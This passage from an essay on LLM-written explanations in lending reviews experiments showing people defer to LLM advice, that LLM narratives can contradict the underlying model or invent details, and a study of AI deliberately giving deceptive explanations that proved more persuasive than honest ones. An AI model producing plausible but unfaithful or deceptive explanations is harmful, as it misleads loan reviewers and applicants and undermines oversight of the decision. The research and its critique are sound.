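Participants also named the three factors that mattered most to their decision, and He and colleagues compared these with the SHAP ranking. The match was significantly worse with the LLM assistant than with any other explanation tool. So people tended to follow the model but give different reasons from the model's. This is awkward for a lender, because the reasons given for a refusal have to be the ones the reviewer actually considered, and a reviewer who mostly deferred to the advice may not have any of their own.

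The results have limits. Only three of the ten recommendations were wrong, so each person's self-reliance was measured on at most three cases. The participants were not loan officers. He and colleagues added the LLM assistant as a follow-up, after registering their hypotheses about the other interfaces.

A preregistered experiment points to the same conclusion. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) had 320 people each make 20 predictions about whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned above a threshold. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three quarters also saw its explanation, which was neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive.

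Explanations did not significantly change accuracy. People followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than with none, and an exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. The most persuasive style did not increase reliance further. A lender therefore cannot count on a neutral tone to avoid this problem.

These reasons were GPT-4o's accounts of its own predictions, and they were compared with giving no reasons at all. A lender with a scorecard most needs to know whether a narrated list of true reasons works better for reviewers than the same list in plain form. The closest comparison is between the dashboard and the assistant in He and colleagues' study, where the plainer dashboard did better.

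### Why ratings don't measure faithfulness

In a separate survey by Martens and colleagues, 66 members of the public found the GPT-4 stories convincing in 93% of cases. But the prompt had asked for a plausible, fluent story about why the model could have made its prediction, so the high score mostly shows that GPT-4 followed the prompt. In one of the printed stories, a loan applicant lives in "their own house", although he is listed as a renter in his record. Several of the 36 data scientists who also rated stories were more wary, and one complained that a narrative was "postulating beyond the facts".

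The credit system *GraphCredit*, by Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), predicts defaults with a neural network that also uses the default rates of a borrower's occupation, area and loan purpose. An LLM then writes a risk report. According to the abstract, human and LLM evaluations gave these reports an explainability score 17.98% higher than SHAP's, but the evaluation section describes only one rater, GPT-4o, which scored reports on 100 borrowers. The average score rose from 76.01 to 89.68 out of 100, a gain of 13.67 points, or 17.98%.

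GPT-4o rated whether the report contained specific business information (30% of the score), built a reasonable causal chain (30%), and gave practical guidance for a decision (40%). It did not rate whether the report matched the model, and invented causes can even raise the causal-chain score.

In the printed example, a report based on SHAP alone names annual income as the main factor that raised the borrower's predicted risk. The narrative, apparently about the same borrower, says that income and debt levels "perform excellently", lists healthy finances as a strength, and recommends approval. A loan officer would find the narrative more sensible, but it hides the effect of income on the prediction, which was the part of the model's behavior that most needed questioning. Chandrasekaran and colleagues' medical narratives showed the same weakness in their ratings, which improved greatly for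 readability but almost not at all for faithfulness.

People's ratings of their own understanding are no more reliable. *ContextualSHAP* (2025) reports an earlier study in which adding a ChatGPT summary to a LIME or SHAP chart improved comprehension, but that study seems to have measured how well people felt they understood. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026), Baer, Zhang and colleagues tested whether that feeling is reliable. They simulated an AI that classified graphs, and highlighted the part of each graph it had supposedly used. The highlight overlapped the true region by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. After 20 practice rounds, the 200 participants predicted the AI's answers.

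People predicted worse with explanations at 70% and 55% correctness than at 100%, while the result for 85% was inconclusive. Their ratings tracked their real performance only when the explanations were fully correct, whereas a lender would want a satisfaction survey to be informative when something is wrong. The task was artificial and involved no text, so the results give little indication of how large the effect would be for letters.

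Readers' reported confidence and trust can also be misleading. In Belton and colleagues' experiment, 72% of people who saw only the data felt able to challenge a wrong decision, compared with 76% to 78% of people in the other groups, who were worse at doing so overall. In He and colleagues' study, people with the LLM assistant deferred to wrong advice the most, even though they reported slightly less trust than people with the other explanation tools. The difference in trust was not statistically significant.

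Unlike these experiments, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations designed to deceive. In it, 1,192 people rated whether 20 headlines or trivia statements were true. An AI then gave its verdict, with or without an explanation, and people could revise their ratings. About half the verdicts were deliberately wrong. Wrong verdicts with an explanation raised belief in false headlines more than wrong verdicts alone, and the deceptive explanations were more persuasive than the honest ones. The trivia results deserve some caution, because one printed example labels a true explanation, that a plane's black box is bright orange, as deceptive.

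Readers found explanations that didn't logically support the verdict less credible. This skepticism protects applicants against clumsy letters but not against the plausible falsehoods in the Antwerp study, where the stated reason would have been a good reason for refusal.

### When the committee reads the memo

In business lending, the reader may be a committee. The payments news site PYMNTS reported in October 2026 that banks were letting AI score borrowers and draft loan memos, often without updating their own rules (*AI Is Changing How Banks Decide Who Gets a Business Loan*). A bank could describe such a memo as a summary of the decision material, but whether it is only a summary depends on what the committee reads.

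Suppose a bakery applies for a loan, and the bank's model estimates a 6% chance of default. The bank usually refuses at 5% or more, but its committee can make exceptions. The bakery's sales grew by 30% last year, and a single supermarket buys 70% of its bread. One memo to the committee opens with the growth, mentions that the owners repaid two earlier loans, and calls the estimate "slightly above our usual limit". Another opens with the supermarket and calls the estimate "above our limit". The committee might well approve the loan after reading the first memo and refuse it after reading the second.

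Both memos are accurate, so a validator that checks each statement against the record would pass them both. The score is also the same, so it can't explain why one memo leads to approval and the other to refusal. The LLM's choice of what to put first determined the outcome, which makes the LLM the decision component, whatever the bank's documents call it. If the committee refuses, it can truthfully cite the supermarket as its reason, but nobody can say why the LLM put the supermarket before the growth.

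The prompt can influence that choice before anyone reads the file. Chappidi and colleagues gave LLMs different roles on the same clinical cases and found that the role could change both their output and the resulting decision. An LLM prompted for "the case for this loan" will write a different memo from one prompted for a second opinion.

A shared memo weakens a committee's ability to catch what one person misses. Suppose the memo leaves out the supermarket. If all five members read only the memo, none can notice the problem. If they read the full file separately and each has a 50% chance of noticing it, the chance that all five miss it is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

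A bank can measure the memo's influence on past applications. It would write two accurate memos for each file, give them to different reviewers with the same score, and calculate

memo effect = approval rate with the favourable memo − approval rate with the unfavourable memo

A bank could measure how much the memo's wording and the model's score each affect decisions by changing one while keeping the other fixed. If the wording has the larger effect, the bank should validate the memo writer as strictly as it validates the model.

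Asking reviewers to record a view before they read the memo is a sensible precaution, but it may not be enough. In a study by He and colleagues, all participants committed to an answer first, yet those with the LLM assistant still abandoned most of their correct answers when its advice was wrong. Bankers know more about lending than those participants and have to answer for bad loans, so they may be better at resisting wrong advice. The recorded view still lets an auditor count how often the memo changed a reviewer's mind. A stronger precaution is to have one committee member read the file instead of the memo and speak first. Ordinary code can also put the score, the largest contributions in each direction and a list of any missing documents at the top of every memo, so that the LLM doesn't determine what the committee sees first.
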